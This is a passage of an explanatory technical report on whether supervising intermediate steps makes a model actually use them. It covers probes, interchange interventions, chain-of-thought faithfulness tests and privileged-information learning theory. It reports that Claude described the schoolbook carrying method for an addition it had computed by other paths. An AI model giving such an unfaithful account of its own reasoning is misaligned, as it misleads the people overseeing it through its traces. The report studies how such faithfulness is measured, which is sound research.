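# Does Supervising Intermediate Steps Shape the Process a Model Actually Uses?

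## Predicting a step and using a step

Step-level supervision trains a model on the intermediate steps of a task as well as on its final answer. A network learning multiplication can train on the partial products along with the result. A language model learning to solve word problems can train on worked solutions, or on a mark for each line of its own solution. The alternative, outcome supervision, bases the training signal only on the final answer.

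Developers supervise steps partly because models learn slowly from final answers alone. A reward for the right answer is easy to compute wherever a program can check it, but it doesn't show which step caused a success or a failure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Developers also hope that someone who can inspect and correct the steps might control how a model reaches its answers as well as which answers it gives. This requires the displayed steps to be part of the calculation behind the answer, but a model can produce perfect steps and get its answer some other way.

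### Networks, traces and training signals

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. It processes an input through a stack of layers, and the vector of numbers at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Training aims to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The training program uses the gradient to shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss has no term for hidden states unless someone adds one.

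A language model outputs text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of its next input. The intermediate steps it writes before its answer are its written trace, also called its chain of thought. Because the trace becomes input, the model can use a number written there in later calculations. But it can also produce the answer from hidden states that never depended on that number, and the text may look the same either way.

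The outcome reward is 1 if a checking program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, in which each term scores one step given the question and the steps so far. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of supervision by whether steps are labeled. Process supervision labels each step 0 or 1. Outcome supervision may show the learner every intermediate state of a solution, but it doesn't mark any of them as valid or invalid. In this report, step-level supervision includes more than such labels and takes four forms.

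In the simplest kind of step supervision, the training text contains written steps such as "12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360, 48 + 360 = 408", and the model learns to reproduce them token by token.

When training rewards individual steps, the model writes its own solution and a grader scores each step. The grader may be a person or a process reward model, a second model trained to judge steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a loop in which developers collect judged steps, train the grader on them, and use it to pick or reward solutions, which gives them better data for training the next grader.

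Adding targets for hidden states doesn't change the text. The developer attaches a small extra output to some layer and adds an auxiliary loss, such as the error in predicting 48 from the hidden state there. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus a weight times the auxiliary loss. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of total loss for small language models that reason in hidden states without writing the steps down. The parts used only for the auxiliary loss are removed after training, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run.

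The last form gives a teacher model privileged information, which is information about a training example that is available during training but not when the model is used. For example, the teacher is given the worked solution to 12 × 34, and a student given only the question is trained to match the teacher's predictions. The student gets information from the solution only through the teacher's outputs, and the intermediate result 48 need not be a separate target for it.

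### Two networks that multiply

Suppose that for 12 × 34, a network must output the partial products 48 and 360 and the answer 408. The loss is the sum of the three outputs' squared errors over many multiplications.

Network A computes 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, holds both in its hidden states, and adds them to get 408. Network B splits the 12 instead, computing 10 × 34 = 340 and 2 × 34 = 68, and adds those to get 408. A separate branch of Network B computes 48 and 360 for the two step outputs, but nothing in that branch feeds into the answer. Both networks output 48, 360 and 408, and both have zero training loss.

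If we overwrite the internal 48 with 58 and let the rest of the calculation run, Network A answers 418. Network B still answers 408, although its step output now shows 58.

Network B has a shortcut, a route from the question to the answer that bypasses the supervised steps. This shortcut is valid arithmetic and works for every pair of two-digit numbers. A memorised table of answers would also be a shortcut, but it would fail on any multiplication outside the table.

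Something close to Network B exists in practice. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and one that computes the exact last digit. When they asked Claude how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

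The two networks show the difference between outputting a step correctly, encoding it, and using it, which are easy to confuse. A network outputs the step correctly if 48 appears where it should. It encodes the step if someone can read the value off its hidden states. It uses the step if changing the value, inside the model or in the written trace, changes the answer accordingly. Network A does all three, while Network B outputs and encodes 48 without using it.

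Checking the first claim only requires comparing the output with the correct value, or having a person or program review the written trace line by line. Checking the other two requires a different kind of access.

### Reading a value out with a probe

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a quantity from a hidden state with a weighted sum. The researcher freezes the network, collects its hidden states on many inputs, fits the probe's weights, and tests the probe on inputs not used in the fitting. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to 2017 work by Alain and Bengio, who used such classifiers to see how well each layer of a network exposed information about the network's task.

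A probe's high accuracy on fresh inputs is evidence that the model encodes the step, but it can overstate how well, because the probe also learns during training. Researchers therefore compare the score with a control task, in which the probe must learn arbitrary labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case where a probe reached 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control. The two tasks differed far more in how many bits it took to describe the labels with the probe's help, which was 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. If a linear probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the step is absent, because a network can hold a value in a form that no weighted sum recovers.

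None of this shows whether the model uses the step, because fitting a probe involves only the hidden state and the step's correct value, not how the model gets from the hidden state to its answer. A probe on Network B would find 48 every time.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a network that computes a step without using it. The network adds three numbers and has three hidden units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third number. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units contain 3, 6 and 3. The output copies the second unit and multiplies the other two by zero, so the first unit has no effect on the output, even though a probe can read the partial sum from it perfectly.

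That network was constructed, but Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that trained networks can also carry information their task does not need. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs with main verbs in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe for tense scored 82.8% on one of these encoders, where guessing would give 50%, and 82.9% on the same encoder trained on an equally large ordinary sample. Much of the information had come from pretrained word vectors. With random vectors both scores fell to about 63%, but the encoders still carried tense to about the same degree whether or not the task could use it. In an artificial task on strings of letters, a probe could also detect a letter that the researchers had scattered through the training data as noise.

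Probe accuracy does not even show which properties matter more to a model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions worsened. The decline did not correlate with how accurately a probe had predicted the property.

More recently, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that does pick up something the model uses. The probe detects truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and the researchers broke the model's hidden state into thousands of separate features. Of the 16 features most aligned with the probe, only 2 were among the 16 to which the model's true-or-false output was most sensitive. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending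 on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. On held-out data, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features did have a weak effect on the answers.

### Changing a value and watching the answer

A researcher has to intervene on a network to test whether it uses a step. Overwriting 48 with 58 was an idealised intervention, because a real network stores a number as a pattern across many units and a researcher cannot simply type in a new number. The usual solution is to copy the pattern from another run. The first partial product in 29 × 32 is 29 × 2 = 58, so the researcher runs the network on 29 × 32, copies the hidden state at the place that holds the first partial product, and pastes it into the run on 12 × 34. If the network works like Network A, the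 answer becomes 58 + 360 = 418.

Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. They test whether the network's answer after the swap matches the answer the supposed algorithm gives when its own variable takes the borrowed value. For example, if a network adds 1, 2 and 3 by first computing 1 + 2, then replacing this partial sum with the one from the inputs 4, 5 and 6 should change its answer to 9 + 3 = 12. Full verification requires a match for every pair of inputs.

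The test is informative because it predicts a specific answer. Almost any damage to a hidden state can change an answer, so a change from 408 to 1,377 would show only that the intervention had disrupted the computation. A good intervention alters one factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and comes with a prediction of the new answer. Anthropic's researchers met that standard with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model had used Texas as an intermediate step without writing it down.

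Even a successful swap may not identify a unique algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two candidate algorithms on a tiny network trained to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true, and found perfect implementations of both. Interventions give much better evidence than probes that a model uses a step, but that evidence always depends on a hypothesis about what the steps are and where in the network they occur.

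A simpler method for written traces is to edit the text, for example by changing "12 × 4 = 48" to "12 × 4 = 58", and let the model continue. An answer of 418 indicates that the model used the written number. An answer of 408 means that the edit did not affect the answer, perhaps because the model already had the product in its hidden states or recalculated it from the question. A related test cuts the trace short and asks for the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) applied this test after every sentence, on the reasoning that steps that no longer change the answer were probably written after the model had settled on it.

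Editing a written step and swapping the hidden states at that step can give different estimates of how much a model depends on it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-4B chains of two to six lookups among invented words. Editing a written step changed the final answer to the predicted word in 88.2% of cases. Swapping the hidden states at the same step did so in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% for swaps at random positions. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model depends on its steps, because it may just be rereading an altered transcript. That is plausible, but some of the gap may reflect the limits of swapping, since swapping the hidden states of the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

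The choice of examples also affects the result. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) used arithmetic problems for which a program can compute the right answer after any edit. Counting only the problems the model GLM-5.3 had originally solved raised its rate of appropriate answer changes by 7.4 percentage points.

### Why the loss cannot choose, and what might

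A loss computed only from outputs is the same for any two networks that give the same outputs on every training example, whatever the formula and however many examples there are. Supervising the partial products adds two more outputs, and Network A and Network B both get them right, so their losses are still equal. With squared errors the gradient is also zero for both networks, so it does not move training away from Network B.

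He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The price of knowing how a network computes* that when two mechanisms produce identical results in every experiment a researcher can run, no amount of data can certify a claim that holds for only one of them. They built such a pair, a network with feedback loops and a one-way chain that match at the moment of output. But recording a single internal unit favoured the correct mechanism by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

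Ordinary training produces such differences on its own. In a study by He and colleagues, ten training runs of one small language model, Pythia-160m, differed only in their random seed. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate at working out which person in a sentence receives something. In two runs, a single attention head, one of the model's 144 components for moving information between words, was enough to carry the answer. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and in the remaining run the smallest sufficient set they found had five.

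So something other than the final loss determines which mechanism a network learns. Architecture is the most direct influence. If the last layer receives only the two partial products, Network B is impossible. Depth also matters, because a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before producing an answer.

Training data can favour one route over another when the two give different answers on some input. The routes through 48 + 360 and 340 + 68 agree on every multiplication, but a memorised table fails once the training set includes problems outside it. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) of how language models reason in several steps, describes networks that first memorise combined facts and only much later switch to a circuit that combines the basic facts step by step. The switch comes sooner with more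 combined facts per basic fact in the training data, smaller initial weights, or stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

How training unfolds matters because the gradient, unlike the loss, depends on a network's internals. Two half-trained networks with equal outputs can have different gradients and move apart. If a shortcut brings the error in the answer to zero early, training on the answer no longer pushes the network to connect 48 to it. If 48 is available first, in a hidden state from which the answer is easy to compute, the connection may form before the shortcut does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how a network's history can affect its internal structure by comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, pixel for pixel. The network found by an open-ended evolutionary search built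 the skull from orderly, reusable parts, while the one produced by conventional gradient training on that image split the same regularities into tangled fragments.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a preference among equally good solutions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. It gives each solution a complexity λ, which is lower when many nearby settings of the weights work about as well. Let ℓ be the average loss and n the number of training examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the log-odds of Network A over Network B are

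n × [ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)] + [λ(B) − λ(A)] × log n.

When the losses are equal, the first part drops out and the odds become n raised to the power λ(B) − λ(A). A difference of one half gives Network A odds of about 100 to 1 after 10,000 examples. The formula describes Bayesian inference, which weighs all settings of the weights at once, and gradient training need not follow it. Using the supervised steps does not in itself improve a network's odds under the formula. If Network B's extra branch adds little to λ(B) and its own route to 408 is simpler than Network A's, Network B has the better odds.

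## What privileged information and generalized distillation establish

The theory of privileged information predates language models trained on worked solutions. It gives precise conditions under which a teacher with extra information can help a student, and it deals almost entirely with how quickly the student's error rate falls as it gets more examples.

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, introduced learning with privileged information. Ordinary training data are pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. In their setting the learner gets triplets (x, x∗, y), where x∗ is privileged information that the finished classifier won't have. If x is a biopsy image and y is whether the tissue is cancerous, x∗ could be a pathologist's report on the image. If x is a protein's amino-acid sequence, x∗ could be the protein's three-dimensional structure, and if x is the past of a time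 series, x∗ could be its later values. To tell handwritten 5s from 8s in images of 10 by 10 pixels, Vapnik and Vashist used an independent expert's poetic descriptions of the digits as x∗. They turned each description into 21 scores, and Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, lists stability, aggressiveness and tilting to the right among them.

So x∗ covers more than intermediate steps. A patient's symptoms after six months are an intermediate step between today's symptoms and the outcome after a year, but a protein's structure is more like a better view of the same object.

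### Slack values and the speed of learning

Learning theory bounds the error of a rule chosen from a set of candidates. The set's VC dimension h, a measure of its flexibility, is the size of the largest collection of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. If some candidate classifies all n training examples correctly, its error on new examples is at most of order h/n. If none does, the bound is the training error plus a term of order √(h/n). With h = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing h/n to 0.001 takes a thousand examples, while reducing √(h/n) to 0.001 takes a million. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the comparison as 320 examples against 100,000.

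They look for the cause of this gap in the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that computes w·x + b and predicts the class +1 or −1 from the sign. Training looks for the smallest weights w that satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example, which leaves the widest margin between the classes. Often no weights satisfy all these constraints, so the SVM allows each example a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) falls short of 1. An example that scores 0.3 on the correct side has a slack of 0.7, and one that scores 0.5 on the wrong side has a slack of 1.5.

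Vapnik and Izmailov guess that the slow rate comes from estimating the slacks. With 50 features and 200 examples, an SVM estimates 50 weights if the data is separable, but if the data has errors it must also estimate 200 slacks, which makes more unknowns than examples. To support the guess, they consider an oracle that supplies the slacks of the best possible rule. The learner then only has to find weights that satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ with ξᵢ known, and its error approaches that of the best rule at the rate 1/n.

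No real teacher knows the slacks, but x∗ may make them predictable. A pathologist who writes that the origin of some abnormal cells is unclear has marked a hard example, for which a large slack would be reasonable. The method SVM+ therefore estimates each slack from x∗ with a correcting function, w∗·x∗ + d, and learns this function together with the classifier. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, write the objective as

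minimise ½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w∗‖² + C Σᵢ (w∗·x∗ᵢ + d)

subject, for every example, to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w∗·x∗ᵢ + d) and w∗·x∗ᵢ + d ≥ 0.

The ½‖w‖² term favours a wide margin, as in an ordinary SVM. The term with γ keeps the correcting function simple, so it cannot assign slacks arbitrarily. The sum is the total estimated slack, and C sets its weight in the objective. The constraints let an example fall short of the margin by no more than the slack estimated from its x∗, and no slack can be negative. After training, the user discards w∗ and d and classifies with w and b.

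The fast rate is not automatic. Garg (2013), in *COS 511*, notes from a lecture by Vapnik, gives the bound for SVM+. The classifier's error is at most the probability that the estimated slack exceeds 1, plus a term of order (h + h∗)/n, where h∗ is the VC dimension of the correcting functions. The added term shrinks quickly, but in standard situations the probability converges to its best achievable value at the slow rate of √(h∗/n). Learning speeds up only if x∗ and the set of correcting functions suit the problem unusually well. Vapnik and Izmailov regard choosing them as the skill that separates good teachers from poor ones, which leaves open how often such good teachers exist.

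### Similarity control and knowledge transfer

The classifier that SVM+ produces is a weighted vote of the training examples, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b, where K measures how similar two inputs are. The privileged information x∗ affects only the coefficients αᵢ, because SVM+ also compares examples by the similarity of their x∗ during training. Vapnik and Izmailov call this similarity control.

*Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM* (Lapin, Hein and Schiele, 2014) showed that an SVM with a suitable weight on each training example can reproduce any SVM+ solution, but SVM+ cannot reproduce every weighted SVM solution. With enough validation data, learned weights can outperform SVM+. In the biopsy case, the pathologist's reports change how much each image counts in training, but the finished classifier doesn't have to work out anything the reports describe.

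Knowledge transfer, the other mechanism in Vapnik and Izmailov's paper, starts by fitting a classifier to x∗ and approximating it by a sum of a few simpler functions of x∗, which they call fragments of knowledge. For each fragment, they then fit a regression that predicts its value from x. The student's classifier takes these predicted values as inputs. They hope each fragment is easier to learn from x than the whole rule.

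They tried this on aerial video, detecting targets in images from a wide-view, low-resolution camera, with images from a narrow-view, high-resolution camera as privileged information. The ordinary input had 15 features and the privileged input had 116, and they fitted a regression to predict each of the 116 from the 15. They compared error rates over 50 random training sets of each size, from 64 to 192 examples. The advantage of knowledge transfer over the ordinary SVM grew with the size of the training set. At 192 examples, it closed almost 70% of the gap between the ordinary SVM and one that used the high-resolution features. The SVM with direct access to those features still made half as many errors as the student trained with knowledge transfer.

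If the teacher's rule is linear in x∗, its only fragment is its own output. Vapnik and Izmailov expect no improvement in that case, because predicting this output from x is about as hard as the original task.

### A proof of the faster rate, and a correction

Pechyony and Vapnik proved that privileged information can give a 1/n rate where ordinary learning achieves only 1/√n. Their learner chooses a decision rule for x and a correcting function for x∗ together, with penalties for the correcting function's loss and for any amount by which the rule's loss exceeds it. Their main assumption is that some available correcting function matches the losses of the best decision rule on every example that can occur. Under this and two more technical assumptions, the learned rule's error approaches that of the best rule at the rate 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, once n passes a threshold.

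They constructed an example with four possible inputs on a line. The best rule has an error of 1/4 − 2ε, and a very different rule has an error of 1/4 + ε. If ε is 0.001, the errors are 24.8% and 25.1%, and an ordinary learner needs many examples to tell the rules apart. Its fast bound applies only above 1/(18ε²) examples, or about 55,600. The teacher chooses the privileged information x∗ so that every correcting function compatible with the inferior rule has an error of at least 1/2. This makes the inferior rule easy to reject, and the fast bound then applies with as few as 12 examples.

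In *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, Sharoni and Sabato (2023) found a mistake in Pechyony and Vapnik's proof, which took the VC dimension of the joint problem to be the sum of the dimensions of the decision rules (d) and the correcting functions (d∗). Sharoni and Sabato constructed two sets of dimension d whose joint dimension is 3d, and proved an upper bound of about 13.77(d + d∗ + 1) for binary losses. Since the joint dimension is at most a constant times the sum, the 1/n rate should still hold. The proof of the 12-example threshold relied on the false equality, so the threshold is no longer proven.

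They also compared the best available error bounds with and without x∗, and found that the privileged bound can be better only if d∗ is at most about 2.25 times d. High-resolution images are a natural kind of privileged information for a classifier of low-resolution images, but rules for them may well be too flexible to meet this condition. This limit applies to worst-case guarantees for one learning method, so a student might still benefit in practice.

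### Generalized distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's distillation trains a small model to copy the output probabilities of a large one. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, combined it with Vapnik's triplets, so that the teacher may see something other than what the student sees. Generalized distillation has three steps:

1. Train a teacher f_t to predict y from x∗.
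2. Compute the teacher's soft label for each training example, sᵢ = σ(f_t(x∗ᵢ)/T).
3. Train a student f_s, which sees only x, to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ [(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ)))].

Here σ is the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives a low probability to a class with a high target probability. Raising the temperature T makes the teacher's labels softer, meaning that probability is spread more evenly across the classes. If the teacher scores two classes 4 and 0, its soft label is 98% to 2% at T = 1 and 73% to 27% at T = 4. The imitation parameter λ (unrelated to the complexity λ of singular learning theory) sets how much the student copies the teacher, from λ = 0 (true labels only) to λ = 1 (teacher's labels only).

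Generalized distillation is ordinary distillation when the teacher's input x∗ is the same as the student's input x and the teacher is the more flexible model. In Vapnik's setting, the teacher is a simple model with a rich input x∗, and the student is a flexible model with a plain input x.

To find out when a teacher helps, Lopez-Paz and colleagues set λ = 1 and compare two bounds on the student's error. Let R be the expected error of a model, f the true function, and |F_s| and |F_t| the capacities of the student's and teacher's model classes. Each ε below is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because the class does not contain the target. They assume three rates:

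- For a student that learns from labels, R(f_s) − R(f) ≤ O(|F_s|/√n) + ε_s.
- For the teacher, R(f_t) − R(f) ≤ O(|F_t|/n) + ε_t.
- For a student that copies the teacher, R(f_s) − R(f_t) ≤ O(|F_s|/n^α) + ε_l, with α between ½ and 1.

The copying student's distance from the truth is its distance from the teacher plus the teacher's distance from the truth. Adding the two bounds, and using the fact that 1/n is never larger than 1/n^α, gives

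R(f_s) − R(f) ≤ O((|F_s| + |F_t|)/n^α) + ε_l + ε_t.

The teacher therefore improves the guarantee if

O((|F_s| + |F_t|)/n^α) + ε_l + ε_t ≤ O(|F_s|/√n) + ε_s.

The improvement depends on the two fast rates, which are assumed. Only the step that adds the bounds together is derived. For example, if the student has a capacity of 50 and the teacher has a capacity of 3, with 10,000 examples, constants of 1 and no leftover errors, the bound for learning from labels is 50/100 = 0.5. With α = 1, the bound for copying the teacher is much lower, at 53/10,000 = 0.0053. With α = ½, it is 53/100 = 0.53, slightly worse than learning from labels.

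Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe that α usually exceeds ½, because a soft label contains a real number for each class, while a hard label contains a single bit. This is a reason to expect faster learning on some problems, but it doesn't establish a rate for any of them. Comparing upper bounds also cannot show that the actual errors rank in the same order.

### Four kinds of privileged information

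They then used four simulations to test when distillation works. In each, the examples have 50 features drawn from a normal distribution, and a random weight vector v determines the correct class. Each simulation uses 200 training examples and 10,000 test examples, and is repeated 100 times. Teacher and student are both linear classifiers, with λ = T = 1.

| What x∗ contains | Teacher using x∗ | Student trained on labels | Distilled student |
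|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value of v·x, where the labels contain noise | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The features without the noise in x | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three relevant features, the same for all examples | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Three relevant features, chosen anew for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the simulation with noisy labels, x∗ is a single number that gives each example's position relative to the true boundary, so the teacher has almost nothing to learn. Its soft labels are a smooth, noise-free function of v·x, and 200 of them are more than enough to determine the student's 50 weights. The noise flips 4% to 5% of the labels in both the training and test sets, so the distilled student is about as accurate as any classifier could be. Vapnik and Izmailov's warning about linear teachers does not hold here, because one precise score per example gives the student much more information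 than one noisy label.

With clean features as x∗, distillation gained two points, which was not statistically significant. Lopez-Paz and colleagues say this is because x∗ is independent of the noise in x and adds nothing about the map from x to y. x∗ is indeed independent of the noise, and because that noise is as strong as the signal, no classifier that sees only x can exceed 75%. The claim that x∗ adds nothing about the map is a little too strong, because clean features do help the teacher estimate v. A student that applied the teacher's weights to its own noisy features would score about 73%. But distillation passes on only the teacher's outputs, which depend on clean values that the student cannot recover.

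When the same three features are relevant in every example, the teacher estimates 3 weights instead of 50. Its outputs indicate which features matter. A linear student can represent this fact about the map from x to y by setting the other 47 weights close to zero. Distillation recovers almost all of the teacher's advantage.

When the relevant features differ from one example to the next, x∗ is still very informative about how to get from x to y, but the student cannot use it because a fixed set of 50 weights cannot select different features for different examples. Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare this case to a box drawn around the object in a photograph. The comparison understates what a student could learn from photographs, where the pixels show where the object is and a deep network could learn to find it. In the simulation, x contains no information about which three features matter,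 so even a much more flexible student could not identify them.

### Whether the gains survive more data and longer training

A teacher's help can be expected to fade as the student gets more data. Suppose a teacher sees both the image x and the report x∗ and has learned the true probabilities. For a certain kind of image, two kinds of report are equally common. The teacher puts the probability of cancer at 90% with one and 30% with the other. A student that sees only the image does best to predict the average, 60%, and it would learn the same 60% from ordinary labels on many such images. So at T = 1 and with unlimited data, the student learns the same function from a good teacher as from ordinary labels, and the teacher can only help it learn that function sooner.

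In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) reran the two successful simulations with more data. With noisy labels, the distilled student stayed at 95% while the ordinary one rose from 87% at 200 examples to 94% at 1,000 and 95% at 2,000. With three fixed relevant features, the ordinary student started at 84% and matched the distilled student's 97% at 5,000 examples. This agrees with Lopez-Paz and colleagues, who had written that a teacher helps most when data are scarce.

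Other reruns weakened the result more, because they removed the benefit at the original sample sizes. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had also trained on 300 or 500 handwritten digits, with a teacher that received 28-by-28-pixel images and a student that received the same images at 7 by 7. They stopped after 50 passes through the data. Provodin and colleagues reproduced the gain at that point, but it soon disappeared when they trained all the models longer. The distilled student also needed a teacher trained for 50 passes of its own, so the method saved no computation.

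In an experiment on the joints of a robot arm, the teacher predicted the torque of one joint from the torques of the other six, and the student predicted it from 21 other measurements. The original code divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature, so a higher temperature pushed the student's targets toward zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that always output zero, the student matched its best earlier performance, so its improvement had not come from the other six torques.

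They also tested four larger datasets. In one, the task was to predict whether a customer of an online shop would buy an item, and x∗ recorded whether the customer had clicked on it or put it in the basket, which are real intermediate events on the way to a purchase. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect ranking is 100, the teacher scored 73.2, the ordinary student 63.1 and the distilled student 62.9. On the datasets about heart disease, dangerous asteroids, and smoking and drinking, the teacher was also clearly better, and distillation again did not help the student.

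In theory, too, a teacher can do harm. Provodin and colleagues consider a linear model, y = w·x + v·x∗ + noise, with independent x and x∗. Let d be the number of features in x and k the number in x∗. Leaving out a smaller term, the expected squared error in the student's weights is

d(σ² + ‖v‖²)/(n − d − 1) without a teacher, and

d‖v‖²/(n − d − 1) + dσ²/(n − d − k − 1) with one,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. For 200 examples, d = 50, k = 20 and σ² = ‖v‖² = 1, the error rises from 0.67 to 0.72, because the teacher has to estimate 20 additional weights from the same data. An earlier proof by Yang and colleagues had found a benefit in this model, but their teacher also labelled extra examples for which no true label existed. An image experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues points the same way. Distillation on 300 labelled images did not help the student, while soft labels for all 50,000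 training images did.

Provodin and colleagues conclude that there is no solid evidence that learning with privileged information works in realistic scenarios, though they do not rule it out. The conclusion is fair for large datasets, but their new tests provide little evidence about small ones, since three of the four datasets have between 90,000 and 900,000 records. They also did not rerun the aerial video experiment, where the gain grew with the amount of data, although that experiment stopped at 192 examples. The two synthetic gains at 200 examples are real, but they depend on an x∗ that reveals the exact boundary or the relevant features.

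### Linear and deep students

All these results concern error rates, and the bounds contain no term for how a model arrives at its output. Whether an accuracy gain reveals anything about that process depends on the kind of student.

A more accurate linear student has a different mechanism, because its whole computation is a weighted sum and different predictions require different weights. Two linear students that give the same probabilities for all inputs must also have the same weights, provided that the inputs vary in every direction. (If one feature always duplicated another, the student could shift weight between them without changing any prediction.) In the simulation with three fixed relevant features, accuracy determines the size of the difference. With independent normal features, a student with accuracy a has weights at an angle of (1 − a) × 180° to the correct ones. The privileged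 information identified the relevant features, and distillation shifted the student's weights toward them. This reduced the angle from about 20° to about 5°, and the share of the squared weights that pointed in a wrong direction from about 11% to 1%.

A deep student can compute the same function in many ways, as Networks A and B do when they multiply 12 by 34. Suppose a teacher receives the partial products 48 and 360 as x∗ and learns to add them. On this problem it assigns nearly all its probability to 408, so its soft label is almost identical to the true label. The student loss at T = 1 then reduces to outcome supervision, whatever the value of λ, and carries no information about the teacher's use of the steps. A higher temperature spreads some probability over wrong answers such as 407 or 418, and these may reflect how the teacher adds. But these probabilities are still only targets for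 the student's output, and Network B can match them without using the partial products.

Better accuracy on new multiplications would therefore not show which mechanism such a student had learned. But soft labels change the gradient, so a teacher could lead a deep student to learn one mechanism instead of another. None of the theorems predicts when this happens, and the experiments measured only errors.

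One method, Collier and colleagues' TRAM, does try to shape a network's hidden states with privileged information. It attaches two output branches to a shared stack of layers. Only one branch receives x∗, and the shared layers learn through that branch. Once those layers are trained, the other branch learns to predict from them without x∗. Access to x∗ in training is supposed to improve the hidden states, for instance by identifying which labels came from a careless annotator. TRAM did learn faster than an ordinary network on a simulated task with 30% random labels. But when Provodin and colleagues replaced x∗ with a vector of zeros, TRAM performed the same, so the improvement came from the extra branch and the information in x∗ contributed nothing measurable.

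The surest way to make a student use privileged quantities is to build them into its computation. In *Knowledge transfer in SVM and neural networks*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2017) describe a student that first estimates x∗ from x and then classifies using the estimate. The classifier receives information about x only through the estimated x∗, so changing the estimate can change the answer. However, estimating x∗ can be harder than the classification itself. Lopez-Paz and colleagues point out that writing a pathologist's report from a biopsy image is probably harder than deciding whether the tissue is cancerous. The scheme also works only if the classifier has no other input. In the aerial video experiment, the SVM received the 15 original features alongside the 116 estimated ones, so it could classify without relying on the estimates.

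## Two solvable models of learning from a chain of steps

When the steps of a process form a chain, a learner can estimate each link from data on that link and multiply the links together. *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in at least one family of problems, this beats learning from only the two ends of the chain. The finished predictor carries out none of the steps. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a small attention model that, unlike the first predictor, carries out every step once trained. Both models can be solved exactly, so the effect of the steps is not in doubt in either.

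### Fitting the links and multiplying them

Suppose a doctor wants to predict a patient's condition in four years, Y, from today's measurements, X₁. Past patients' records also contain measurements from the years in between, X₂ to X_T. These are privileged information, because a new patient doesn't have them yet.

The method of Karlsson and colleagues, learning using privileged time series (LuPTS), fits one linear regression for each link. A matrix Â₁ predicts X₂ from X₁, a matrix Â₂ predicts X₃ from X₂, and so on, and a vector β̂ predicts Y from X_T. The product

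θ̂ = Â₁Â₂ ⋯ Â_{T−1}β̂

is a single vector, and the prediction for a new patient is θ̂·X₁. The natural rival is ordinary least squares (OLS), which regresses Y directly on X₁. It has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimators that use only X₁ and Y.

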